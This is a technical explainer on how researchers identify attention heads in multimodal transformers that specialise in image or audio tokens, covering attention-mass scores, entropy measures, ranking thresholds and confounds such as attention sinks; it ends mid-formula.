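# Identifying attention heads that specialise in images or audio in multimodal transformers

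## How images and audio enter a transformer, and what a specialist head is

A transformer is a neural network that works on a sequence of vectors. In a language model, each vector stands for a token (a word or piece of a word), and the network predicts the next token. A multimodal transformer does this with more than one kind of input, or modality. It accepts images, audio or video alongside text, and usually answers in text. Most start from an ordinary language model, called the text backbone, which was trained on text before it was connected to images or audio.

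Each layer of the backbone contains a set of attention heads, which run in parallel and copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. In a standard transformer, only attention heads move information between tokens, so if a model correctly answers a question about a photograph, some heads must have carried the relevant content from the image to the answer. Certain heads might specialise in doing this for images, and others for audio. Researchers have reported such heads, but they do not all define specialisation in the same way.

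### From pixels and sound to tokens

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes the simplest form of the usual arrangement. An encoder, a separately pretrained network, turns an image into a list of vectors, one for each small square patch. An adapter (also called a "projector" or "connector") maps each vector independently to the width of the backbone's token vectors. The backbone then treats the results like embeddings, the vectors it looks up for ordinary words. The paper's experiments train only the adapter and keep the encoder and backbone frozen.

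LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many head studies use, turns each picture into 576 image tokens. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The software crops the picture to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches. CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with their captions, produces one feature vector per patch. The adapter converts these vectors into image tokens, and the model joins them to the embeddings of the user's words in a single sequence. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which uses a small two-layer network as the adapter and Vicuna, a text-only chat model, as the backbone. Liu, Li and colleagues first trained the adapter on 558,000 image-text pairs, then tuned both the adapter and the backbone on 665,000 examples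 of instructions and answers.

An image token is a vector in the right format for the model but matches no vocabulary entry, so Neo and colleagues describe it as a soft prompt. Image tokens mostly stay tied to places in the picture, and the tokens that cover an object hold most of the information about it. The encoder also has attention heads, but they receive only image patches, so they can attend to nothing else. The search for specialist heads therefore concerns the backbone, which holds more than 95 per cent of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

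The number of tokens per image varies between models. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 tokens, as described in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Its successor has an adjustable limit, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists caps from 70 to 1,120 tokens per image. LLaVA-1.6 uses up to about 2,304. The text around an image is often much shorter. In *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* by Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024), inputs averaged 650 tokens, of which 576 came from the image. Image tokens therefore made up nearly nine tenths of the sequence, which matters when attention is summed across tokens.

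Audio enters the same way. Qwen2-Audio, described in *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), is built on the text model Qwen-7B. It first converts the waveform into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An encoder adapted from the speech recogniser Whisper processes the chart, and a pooling step halves the length of the result. Each audio token covers about 40 milliseconds, so a 30-second clip becomes about 750 tokens. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives a much coarser rate of about 160 milliseconds per token, or fewer than 190 tokens for the same clip. That model also inserts written timestamps into the audio at random intervals, so anyone totalling the attention on the audio has to decide how to treat these text tokens.

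Some recent models have no encoder. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, one matrix multiplication turns each patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a token, and another projection does the same for each 40-millisecond slice of raw waveform. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) fed the model the same recordings with different accompanying text and images, and compared the audio tokens' vectors layer by layer. Through the first 12 of 48 layers, the vectors barely changed with the accompanying material (their similarity stayed well above 0.9 on an index with a maximum of 1), but they diverged in later layers. Processing each modality in isolation through these early layers also did not reduce the model's accuracy on questions that require both a picture and a sound. The early layers therefore behave much like an encoder, which makes specialist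 heads harder to identify. A head in layer 5 of such a model may attend only to audio because it is helping to build up the audio tokens, well before the model uses their content to produce an answer.

### Models that keep the image outside the sequence

*Flamingo* (2022), an influential design, instead connects an image to a language model without putting the image in the token sequence. It keeps the language model frozen and adds cross-attention layers between the existing layers. In these new layers, text tokens attend only to the image vectors. A gate starts closed, so the model behaves exactly like the original language model when training begins. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a cross-attention layer after every fourth ordinary layer, which adds roughly 100 billion parameters to the largest model. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language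 Models* (2025) compares models of both designs. Llama 3.2 uses cross-attention, while LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 put image tokens into the prompt.

Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025), in *CASA*, write the difference down precisely. Take text tokens $x_1 \ldots x_T$ and an image $y_1 \ldots y_N$ that arrives after position $K$. With token insertion, the last text token attends to

$$x_1 \ldots x_K \; y_1 \ldots y_N \; x_{K+1} \ldots x_T$$

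all in one operation, so words and image patches compete for the same attention. With cross-attention it attends to $y_1 \ldots y_N$ in one layer and to the text in another, and the model adds the two results. The image vectors also stay as the encoder left them, whereas inserted image tokens pass through every layer and change along the way.

A head can be said to favour images over text only if both are in the same sequence and compete for its attention. Every head in a pure cross-attention layer gives all of its attention to the image, because there is nothing else to attend to. Böhle and colleagues call inserting image tokens into the text sequence the dominant approach, although in their own matched comparisons cross-attention trailed by only a few per cent on most benchmarks.

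### Inside one attention head

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the attention calculation that transformers still use. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rearranged it so that single heads are easier to study. If $x_i$ is the current vector at token $i$, one head does the following.

1. It multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and multiplies the vector of every available token $j$ by another to get a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$. Training sets these matrices.
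2. It scores each pair by the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the key's length $d_k$: $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$. A causal mask rules out later tokens, so a token can draw only on itself and on what came before it.
3. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$. The weights are positive and sum to one.
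4. A third matrix gives each token a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$, and the head averages the values using the weights: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
5. An output projection $W_O$ maps $r_i$ back to full width, and the model adds the result to $x_i$.

Because the attention weights sum to one, more weight on the image leaves less for everything else. When no token has information useful to a head, the full weight must still go somewhere, often to an attention sink, which is a token that receives much attention but carries little information.

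The attention weights determine which tokens a head attends to, while the values and output projection determine what it writes. These can differ widely, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the last token is text and can attend to two image tokens and itself, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so 91 per cent of the attention falls on the image. If the image tokens have value vectors of length 0.1 and the text token has one of length 5, the image contributes at most 0.09 to the weighted average and the text contributes 0.45. The head would look like an image head on an attention map even though it passes on mostly text information.

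Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of source tokens is completely separable from the choice of what to move. They call the first the QK circuit (queries and keys) and the second the OV circuit (values and output projection). The QK circuit produces attention weights, which anyone can plot and read. The OV circuit is much harder to interpret because, as *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out, a value is a dense vector whose individual coordinates have no reason to match anything a person could name. This partly explains why so much research begins with the attention weights.

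The residual stream is the running vector $x_i$, to which every layer adds its output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also explains that all the heads in a layer add to it independently. A researcher can therefore remove one head's contribution without changing the other heads in that layer, though later layers will receive a different input. Bi and colleagues count 1,024 heads in the smaller LLaVA-1.5 (32 layers of 32 heads) and 1,600 in the 13-billion-parameter version.

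What a head writes into the residual stream stays there unless a later component removes it. Once an early head has copied image content onto a text token, a later head can therefore read that content from the text token without attending to the image. The order of image and text also determines whether image tokens can carry information about the question. If the image comes before the question, the causal mask prevents this. The encoder-free Gemma 4 normally puts text first, so its image tokens can carry that information.

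In some newer backbones, not every head can attend to the whole input. In the same Gemma 4 model, five out of six layers restrict each token to a window of recent ones, so an early image can fall outside the window. Qwen3.5-Omni includes Gated Delta Net modules, which keep a running summary of the sequence instead of comparing tokens pair by pair. These modules produce no softmax weights, so a search based on attention maps misses them.

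### Three things "specialist" can mean

In the weakest sense, a specialist head is one that attends mostly to one modality. This depends only on the attention weights $A_{ij}$, so one can check it by running the model and adding up the weights on each modality's tokens. The "visual heads" of Bi and colleagues are specialists in this sense. Their score combines how much attention a head gives the image with how tightly that attention concentrates on a few tokens, and adjusts for the layer. Other studies use different criteria, so a head can count as a specialist in one paper but not in another.

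A stronger claim is that a head carries information from the image or recording to the answer. Whether it does depends on the values, the output projection and everything downstream. The made-up head above does not carry such information, despite its 91 per cent. A head that attends only to text tokens could, if those tokens already contain image content. To test the claim, a researcher has to intervene in the model, for instance by replacing the head's output with its output from a run with a different picture and checking whether the answer changes.

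The strongest claim is that the model depends on the head for one modality and no other. Showing that the head carries information is not enough to support this, because other heads may carry the same content, and the model could then work without any one of them. The claim also requires evidence about the other modalities. When Bi and colleagues disabled their top-scoring heads, accuracy fell much further than when they disabled random ones, but all three of their benchmarks consist of questions about images. The result therefore fits equally well with heads that serve only vision and heads that the backbone uses for every kind of input.

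The second possibility is worth taking seriously because the heads of LLaVA-1.5 come from Vicuna, where they already processed text before any tuning on images. That tuning may have changed their functions or added to them. The frozen backbones of *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* are the extreme case, since any head that attends to image tokens does so with weights learned from text alone. One of these heads might still be useless for text, but that would be surprising and would need evidence.

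### Where the search came from

The study of individual heads began with text. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT, a text model from Google. Some of BERT's heads attended to the direct objects of verbs more than word position alone would predict. One head alone matched pronouns to what they referred to about as well as a rule-based program. Yet no head contained a whole syntactic tree, and in one analysis fewer than half showed any pattern that might encode linguistic structure. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), Michel and colleagues (2019) tested BERT's 144 heads by removing them and found that most contributed very little.

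Around the same time, researchers began to dispute whether attention explains a model's behaviour. Jain and Wallace (2019) showed that they could replace a model's attention weights with very different ones and get the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019) found only a weak link between the attention a token received and its importance for the decision. According to Kadem and Zheng, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) responded by separating two questions that others had treated as one: whether an explanation looks sensible to people, and whether it matches what the model computes. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which interventions then have to test. Rogers and colleagues, writing during the dispute, warned that patterns in single heads give an incomplete account of a model when many layers and non-linear steps follow.

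Interest in specialised heads picked up again in 2024, when Wu and colleagues described "retrieval heads", which help a language model find a particular fact in a very long document. In text, these heads are easier to identify because the word they attend to is often the word the model writes next. Bi and colleagues applied the idea to multimodal models, studying nine versions of LLaVA on several backbones, but they needed a different test because no single image token corresponds to a word of the answer. They chose questions whose answer was one digit from 1 to 7 and, for each head, added up the attention from the answer position to all the image tokens.

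## Computing attention mass on image or audio tokens

The total that Bi and colleagues computed for each head is its attention mass on the image. Most searches for specialist heads start from this number. The same calculation over audio tokens gives a head's attention mass on audio.

### The procedure

A researcher needs a model with open weights and a set of examples, each consisting of a question and an image or recording.

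1. Mark the positions in the input sequence that hold image or audio tokens, and call this set $\mathcal{M}$.
2. Run the model on the full input.
3. Choose a query position $i$, the token whose attention will count. A common choice is the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its answer.
4. For each head $h$ in each layer $l$, read the row of attention weights $A^{(l,h)}_{ij}$ that token $i$ gives to every available token $j$.
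5. Add up the weights on the marked positions. This is the attention mass, a number between 0 and 1: $$a(l,h) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{M}} A^{(l,h)}_{ij}$$
6. Repeat for every example and take each head's average.
7. Rank all the heads in all the layers together, and keep either the top K or every head above a threshold.

In a made-up example, the input has eight tokens: a start token, four image tokens and three question tokens. The last question token is the query position.

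| Token receiving attention | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Image token 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Image token 2 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Image token 3 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Image token 4 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Three question tokens together | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Head A has an attention mass of 0.80 on the image and head B has 0.60. If a second image gives 0.70 and 0.64, the averages are 0.75 and 0.62, so head A ranks higher and a threshold of 0.70 would keep only head A. Attention mass doesn't measure how a head distributes its attention among the image tokens, so these scores don't show that head B puts nine tenths of its image attention on a single token while head A spreads its attention evenly.

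For a 650-token input, the full attention matrices of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads have about 430 million entries, and fast attention software avoids storing them. One row per head comes to only about 670,000 entries in total. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, captured the query and key vectors during a normal run and recalculated just the row they needed. They call the result a proxy for the real attention because the model processes these vectors further before comparing them, for instance to encode each token's position.

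A few hundred examples are enough for a stable ranking. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B on two random halves of the same data, with 200 examples each. The two top-100 lists shared 96 to 99 heads. They computed their scores using the steps above, except that they counted attention only on the part of the image that the question asks about.

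### Which token's attention to read

The causal mask allows the last prompt token to attend to everything before it. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) measure attention from this token in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, on the grounds that it represents the whole sentence. But this measurement misses any head that copied image content onto an earlier text token, such as "zebra" in the question.

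Other researchers therefore average over a set $Q$ of query tokens:

$$a(l,h) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{i \in Q} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{M}} A^{(l,h)}_{ij}$$

*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) measures attention from all the tokens of the question to the relevant evidence. In *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) average over text tokens and count attention on the whole image. They call the result visual attention intensity and plot it for LLaVA-1.5-7B as a map of 32 layers by 32 heads. High values appear in only a few heads, and the pattern changes from layer to layer.

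Yang and colleagues adapted their score from *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (Tang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), which adds up the rows without dividing by their number. In an average over many examples, a question of twenty tokens therefore has about twice the influence of a question of ten. Tang and colleagues also define the score over two sets of query tokens, the instruction tokens while the model reads the prompt and the generated tokens while it writes. Scoring the generated tokens shows which heads attend to the image while the model answers, but it makes examples harder to compare, because answers differ in length and each new token can attend to the words the model has already written.

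*GUI-AIMA* (2025), a method for locating elements on a computer screen, selects a subset of the query tokens by comparing internal vectors. It then weights each head by the attention from those tokens to the image. The reasoning is that raw attention is an unreliable guide to which query tokens matter, because only some heads show the relevant interaction between query and image.

The choice strongly affects which heads rank highest. In Kadir and Sonntag's experiment, switching between the last prompt token, the question tokens and the generated tokens kept a median of only 49 of the top 100 heads. Two unrelated lists would share about nine. Changing the type of question, from asking about a numbered panel in a strip to asking the model to find a named object, kept 55, and swapping comic panels for photographs kept 84.

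Park and colleagues also found, in four models, that the ranking of heads depends on the token at which attention is read. They gave each model five or six photographs and asked which caption fitted the one containing, for example, a zebra. Each head's score was the proportion of trials in which its largest attention mass fell on the correct photograph. When they read attention at the last prompt token instead of at the final mention of the animal, 50 to 60 of the top 100 heads stayed the same, and the correlation between the two full rankings was about 0.7. Moving the query position by one to four tokens made much less difference, with correlations around 0.95. The heads that scored best at the animal's name kept only 34 to 61 per cent of their accuracy at the end of the prompt.

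A ranking therefore describes heads at a particular point in the text. Two studies can identify different "visual heads" in the same model simply because one measured attention at the end of the prompt and the other at the question.

### Sum or per-token mean

Some researchers divide the attention mass by the number of image tokens. Within a single prompt, this cannot change the ranking of heads, because every head has the same divisor, but it can affect which modality a head appears to favour.

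If a LLaVA-1.5 head gives 60 per cent of its attention to 576 image tokens and 40 per cent to 74 text tokens, it favours the image by total attention, but the average text token receives about five times as much attention as the average image token. Both results are correct, because total attention measures how much of the head's attention the whole image takes, while attention per token measures how much a typical image token receives.

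*Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) compares the average attention that the last token gives per image token and per text token, in prompts that contain several worked examples, each with an image and text. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image tokens received negligible attention by this measure in every layer. Their total attention could still be substantial, since many small weights can add up.

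Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, use another per-token measure, the image attention ratio. It divides the average weight on an image token by the average weight on any token. For $n$ image tokens in a sequence of $T$ tokens,

$$R(l,h) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{M}} A^{(l,h)}_{ij}}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} A^{(l,h)}_{ij}}$$

If the row covers the whole sequence, its weights sum to one, so the denominator is $1/T$ and the ratio reduces to $\frac{T}{n}\,a(l,h)$. The factor $T/n$, which multiplies the attention mass, depends only on the prompt. In the example above, $T/n = 8/4 = 2$, so head A has a ratio of 1.6 and head B has 1.2. A ratio above 1 means that image tokens receive more attention than the average token. When 576 of 650 tokens come from the image, a head that attends only to image tokens has a ratio of just 1.13.

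### Where to cut the ranking

Most rankings have no obvious gap between specialist heads and the rest. Kang and colleagues averaged each head's attention mass over 1,000 images with short descriptions of an object, sorted the heads, and set the threshold where the curve bends most sharply. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this threshold was 0.24. They left out the first two layers, which they thought worked differently, and found that other reasonable thresholds led to the same final heads.

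*Counting Circuits* (2026), which examines how models count objects, instead uses a fixed threshold of 40 per cent of a head's attention. For a head to qualify, disabling it must also change the output by more than a set amount.

A single threshold for the whole model favours layers where every head attends heavily to the image. Tang et al. and Yang et al. therefore compare each head only with others in the same layer. A head qualifies if its score exceeds the layer's mean by more than one standard deviation. Suppose one layer has four heads with masses of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86, and another has four with 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.15. A threshold of 0.24 keeps all four heads from the first layer and none from the second. Comparing heads within layers keeps one from each, those with 0.86 and 0.15.

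Attention mass does not show whether the head with 0.15 does something its neighbours do not, or is just the least text-focused head in a layer that barely uses the image. The rule also finds candidates in most layers, whether or not the layer matters for images. If scores were normally distributed, about one head in six would qualify in every layer. A fixed top K at least keeps the number of heads constant between studies, but K is equally arbitrary.

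### Early layers, intermediate layers and model families

Bi and colleagues gave the first broad picture of how attention mass varies across a model. They tested nine versions of LLaVA, with 3.8 to 13 billion parameters, on 5,700 samples from PointQA, a dataset of questions about marked regions of images. They created six test conditions by varying the question and sometimes drawing a box around the relevant region. For each head, they recorded attention to the whole image and to that region.

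Attention to the image was high in the earliest layers, fell, and rose again in intermediate layers before tapering off, though a few heads became active again at the very end. The early peak is harder to interpret than the later rise, because an even spread over a typical PointQA input would already put 89 per cent of a head's attention on the image, and Bi and colleagues found that attention in the first layer was broad. During the later rise, attention was more concentrated on particular areas.

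A head's attention mass depends partly on what the user asks. Naming the object in the question made some additional heads attend to the image, including head 12 in layer 30. Asking vaguely about "beings" or drawing a box on the picture had little effect.

They then compared models head by head. Variants within one family had correlations above 0.8, but models from different families had correlations below 0.1. Bi and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in pretraining. But two families could have similar heads and still show a low correlation, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary when a model begins training from random weights. Head 7 in a Vicuna layer has no reason to match head 7 in a Mistral layer, even if both models contain a head that does the same job.

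The high correlation within families is more informative, and Park and colleagues provide a cleaner test of its cause. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B use the same text backbone but have different image encoders and training data. Their head scores correlated at 0.965, and they shared 86 of their top 100 heads. This suggests that the backbone largely determines which heads attend to images, and that later multimodal training leaves their positions mostly unchanged. Models with 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter backbones also matched closely, with head 10 of layer 21 ranking first in all four models. This agreement would be unlikely if the backbones had been trained independently, so the two sizes may share more of their development than their separate weights suggest.

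### Why rankings shifted between benchmarks

Bi and colleagues also measured attention mass on other benchmarks, and the pattern from PointQA did not hold on all of them. On MMBench, a general multiple-choice test, and POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present, the distinctive activity was mostly in the first few layers.

Bi and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts each layer's internal vectors into a provisional prediction of the next word. On MMBench and POPE the prediction settled soon after the early layers, but on the PointQA questions it kept changing through the middle layers. They attribute this to PointQA requiring the model to "look twice", first to find the marked object and then to search the image for others like it. A yes-or-no question about a single object needs less of this later processing, so heads used to answer it would attend less to the image.

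The explanation is plausible, but the benchmarks differed in both their images and their questions. Separate comparisons by Kadir and Sonntag suggest that the questions matter more, since changing the type of question replaced almost half of the top heads, while changing the images replaced about a sixth. *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads* (2026) reports much steadier rankings, with strong positive correlations between all four of its datasets, which cover photographs, long documents, videos and document pages. Its score counts only attention on the relevant content, and tasks that require the model to find something may use many of the same heads even when the material looks very different.

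### Adding a measure of concentration

To measure how concentrated a head's attention is, Bi and colleagues used entropy, which is low when a few tokens hold most of the weight and high when many tokens share it. For weights $p_1 \ldots p_n$ that sum to one,

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \log p_j, \qquad C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log n}$$

The concentration $C$ is 0 when attention is spread evenly across the tokens and 1 when one token receives all of it. The printed formula has a base-2 logarithm in the denominator, so the entropy must also use base 2 for $C$ to cover this range. With the example's image weights rescaled to sum to one, head A has an entropy of 1.39 and a concentration of 0, while head B has an entropy of 0.43 and a concentration of 0.69.

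The idea was that a head could attend to the image more on one benchmark than another and still keep a recognisable profile of mass and concentration. The full score that Bi and colleagues used to rank heads is

$$\text{score}(l,h) = a(l,h)\,\bigl(1 + C\,f(l)\bigr), \qquad f(l) = \frac{c_1}{l + \epsilon} + c_2 e^{-c_3 l}$$

Here $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are constants, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The function $f$ is largest in early layers, where it compensates for diffuse attention. If $f = 1$, head B scores 1.01 on the first picture and ranks above head A, which stays at 0.80. If $f = 0.1$, as it might be in a later layer, head B scores 0.64 and ranks below head A again.

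The formula favours early layers by design, so finding many early-layer heads in the final list is not independent evidence that early layers matter most. If layers are numbered from 0, the size of $\epsilon$ alone can determine how strongly the first layer dominates.

The added measure seems to have helped only partly. The 13-billion-parameter models had similar profiles on all five benchmarks. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, Bi and colleagues found that the full distributions of mass and concentration on POPE still differed from those on the other benchmarks.

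Kang and colleagues used a different measure, spatial entropy, which accounts for image layout. Ordinary entropy is the same whether the ten patches a head attends to most are side by side or scattered. To calculate spatial entropy, they mark every patch that receives more than the average weight, group touching marked patches into clusters, and take the entropy of the cluster sizes. A single cluster gives 0. Two clusters of twelve and four patches give 0.56 (with natural logarithms), and many small clusters give more.

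For each of the 1,000 images, Kang and colleagues kept the heads above the threshold for attention mass and listed the ten with the lowest spatial entropy. They then ranked the heads by how often each appeared on these lists. To test the ranking, they combined the attention maps of the top three heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B and drew a box around the highlighted area. The box was correct for 87.2 per cent of the object descriptions in a standard test, compared with 23.9 per cent when they chose heads by attention mass alone and 31.3 per cent by spatial entropy alone. Using both criteria but choosing heads separately for each image, instead of using those that appeared most often, gave 67.4 per cent.

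High attention mass is therefore a poor guide to which heads can locate an object, but it helps screen out heads whose compact clusters contain almost none of their attention. The experiment tests how well the attention maps locate objects, not whether the model relies on those heads.

### Whether visual heads have high attention and low entropy

Peng and colleagues studied why asking a model to reason step by step can make it worse at questions about images. They measured the image attention ratio and the entropy of image attention for every head in five models, using 1,500 examples from TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. They conclude that the heads that process visual information have a high image attention ratio and low entropy.

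Peng and colleagues' own measurements show the opposite trend among heads in general. Heads with a higher image attention ratio had higher entropy, with average correlations from 0.92 in Ovis2.5-2B to 0.99 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A typical head that attends more to the image therefore spreads its attention more widely. They present this correlation as support for their claim, but the two are compatible only if the visual heads are exceptions. They do describe the heads that attend to the relevant part of the picture as exceptions, with relatively low entropy and a high attention ratio. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, though, a correlation of 0.99 means that a straight line accounts for about 98 per cent of the variation, which leaves little room for heads that depart far from it.

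Part of the correlation may come from how the entropy was computed. The published formula rescales the image weights to sum to one, which should make entropy independent of the total. Yet in all five models the fitted line passes close to zero, so heads that hardly attend to the image also have almost no entropy. If the weights were rescaled, those heads must place nearly all of their small image attention on one or two tokens, which could happen if they share an attention sink in the image. Lower entropy would also follow automatically if the weights were not rescaled, because a smaller total would then produce a smaller entropy. In the worked example, halving all of head A's image weights would lower its unscaled entropy from 1.29 to 0.92 without changing how that attention is distributed among the image tokens.

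The same issue affects the entropy curves of Yang and colleagues, who compute entropy from the weights without rescaling them. They found lower entropy in some deep layers than in the middle layers but argued, after comparing attention maps, that attention had not become focused again there. They also describe attention to the image as fading in deep layers, which may explain some of the fall in entropy.

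To select visual heads, Peng and colleagues keep the half of the heads with the highest image attention ratio and then, in each layer, take those with the lowest entropy relative to that ratio. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they selected five of the sixteen heads in every layer. Disabling these heads' attention to the image reduced the model's accuracy on TextVQA from 87.6 to 24.3 per cent, while disabling the same number of random heads in each layer left it at 83.4 per cent. They did not disable an equally large set chosen by attention ratio alone, so the test does not separate the effect of low entropy from that of high attention.

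For audio, *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (2026) also starts from attention mass but selects the heads whose mass is related to correct answers. *Inherited Heads* (2026) explains that attention mass alone is ambiguous because a head may attend heavily to a recording either in response to the question or regardless of what the question is.

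## What inflates or shrinks attention mass

Attention mass can be high or low for reasons that have little to do with what a head does. It grows with the number of image or audio tokens, and attention sinks can push it up or down. It doesn't reflect the size of the vectors that a head copies. The same words also draw different amounts of attention when they appear as text, sound or a picture.

### The even-spread baseline

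Suppose a head ignores content and gives every token the same weight. With $T$ tokens in the sequence, each weight is $1/T$, so $n$ image tokens together receive

$$a_{\text{even}} = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{1}{T} = \frac{n}{T}$$

For a typical LLaVA-1.5 input, an even spread of attention would put 576/650, or 89 per cent, of the mass on the image. A head with a mass of 0.85 therefore gives the image slightly less attention than an even spread would, even though it looks like a strong image head.

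The usual correction is to divide the attention mass by the baseline, which gives the image attention ratio of Peng and colleagues. In this example, a head that attends only to the image gets the highest possible image ratio, 1.13, while a head that attends only to the 74 text tokens gets the highest possible text ratio, 8.8.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, defined two measures that compare text with another modality. If $A$ is the attention that a group of tokens receives and $n$ is the number of tokens in it, the Modality Dominance Index (MDI) and the Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) are

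$$\text{MDI} = \frac{A_{\text{text}}/n_{\text{text}}}{A_{\text{other}}/n_{\text{other}}}, \qquad \text{AEI} = \frac{A_{\text{text}}/(A_{\text{text}}+A_{\text{other}})}{n_{\text{text}}/(n_{\text{text}}+n_{\text{other}})}$$

The MDI divides the average attention per text token by the average per non-text token. The AEI is the even-spread ratio calculated for text. Both equal 1 when attention is spread evenly across tokens. The LLaVA-1.5 head described earlier, with 60 per cent of its attention on the image, has an MDI of 5.2 and an AEI of 3.5.

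Wu and colleagues report averages over all the heads in a group of layers, but their formulas work equally well for one head. They found that text received more attention per token than images, video, audio or time series, usually by a wider margin in deeper layers. Graphs, which one model encoded in only about 25 tokens, were the exception.

Their figures also help to explain the high image attention that Bi and colleagues saw in the earliest layers. In the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image received 82.5 per cent of the attention, close to the 83 per cent it would have received if attention had been spread evenly over the average prompt in that experiment. By the last two layers, its share had fallen to 28.4 per cent.

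### Repeated audio and long videos

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of token count by repeating the non-text tokens while keeping the text fixed. In the last two layers of Qwen2-Audio, the MDI was 1.16 with one copy of a speech recording, 6.73 with five and 8.70 with ten. They call this attention dilution, in which redundant tokens spread attention thinly and leave each text token with a relative advantage.

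Softmax alone does not produce this effect within a single head. If every copy gets the same score as the original, the weights of individual audio and text tokens shrink by the same factor, so the MDI stays the same. Averaging over heads could produce the effect, however. Suppose half the heads attend only to text and half only to audio. Copying the audio doesn't change either group's total attention, so if there are ten times as many audio tokens, they share the same half of the attention and the MDI of the averaged attention rises tenfold. A mixture of specialised heads would therefore look like dilution. The scores may also have changed, since Wu and colleagues caution that repeated tokens can affect how the model encodes position.

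Video tokens can receive a large share of total attention but very little per token. In the last two layers of VideoLLaMA3-7B, about 2,340 video tokens together received 50.9 per cent of the attention, and about 15 text tokens received the rest. The average text token received 3.7 per cent and the average video token 0.024 per cent, which gives an MDI of about 157.

A single text token could account for most of that gap, and language models usually have one that receives a large share of the attention. In a made-up case with 15 text tokens and 2,339 video tokens, one text token receives 45 per cent of the attention and all the other tokens share the rest evenly. The MDI is then about 129, even though 14 of the 15 text tokens each receive no more attention than a video token.

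### The sink at the start of the text

The strongest attention sink in a language model is typically the first token. Its key attracts almost every query, and its value is small, so a head that attends to it outputs very little. A multimodal model inherits this sink from its text backbone. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, measured the strongest text sink in seven models whose layers all attend to the full input. On average, it received between 40 and 65 per cent of the attention from the question.

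This attention counts towards text, so it lowers every head's attention mass on the image. One correction is to leave the sink out and rescale the other weights. If the sink receives a share $s$, the corrected mass is $a/(1-s)$. In the eight-token example above, head A had a mass of 0.80 with 0.10 on the start token, and head B had 0.60 with 0.30 on it. Their corrected masses are 0.89 and 0.86, so most of the original difference came from the sink.

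Models that process audio can have further sinks. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports that the sink on the first token was already present in the pretrained language model, but others appeared during fine-tuning, on words of the prompt and on the markers that open and close the audio and video. If a researcher counts the audio markers as audio tokens, a head can score highly for audio while attending very little to the audio itself.

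### Visual attention sinks

Some image tokens also act as sinks. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B attends strongly to the same few patches whether the current word is "knife" or "cup". The internal vectors of these patches have extreme values in the same coordinates as the start token's vector. In this model, those are coordinates 1415 and 2533, inherited from the language model LLaMA-2.

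To detect sinks, Kang and colleagues divide each of these coordinates by the root mean square of the whole vector and take the larger result:

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in D_{\text{sink}}} \frac{|x[d]|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x[k]^2}}$$

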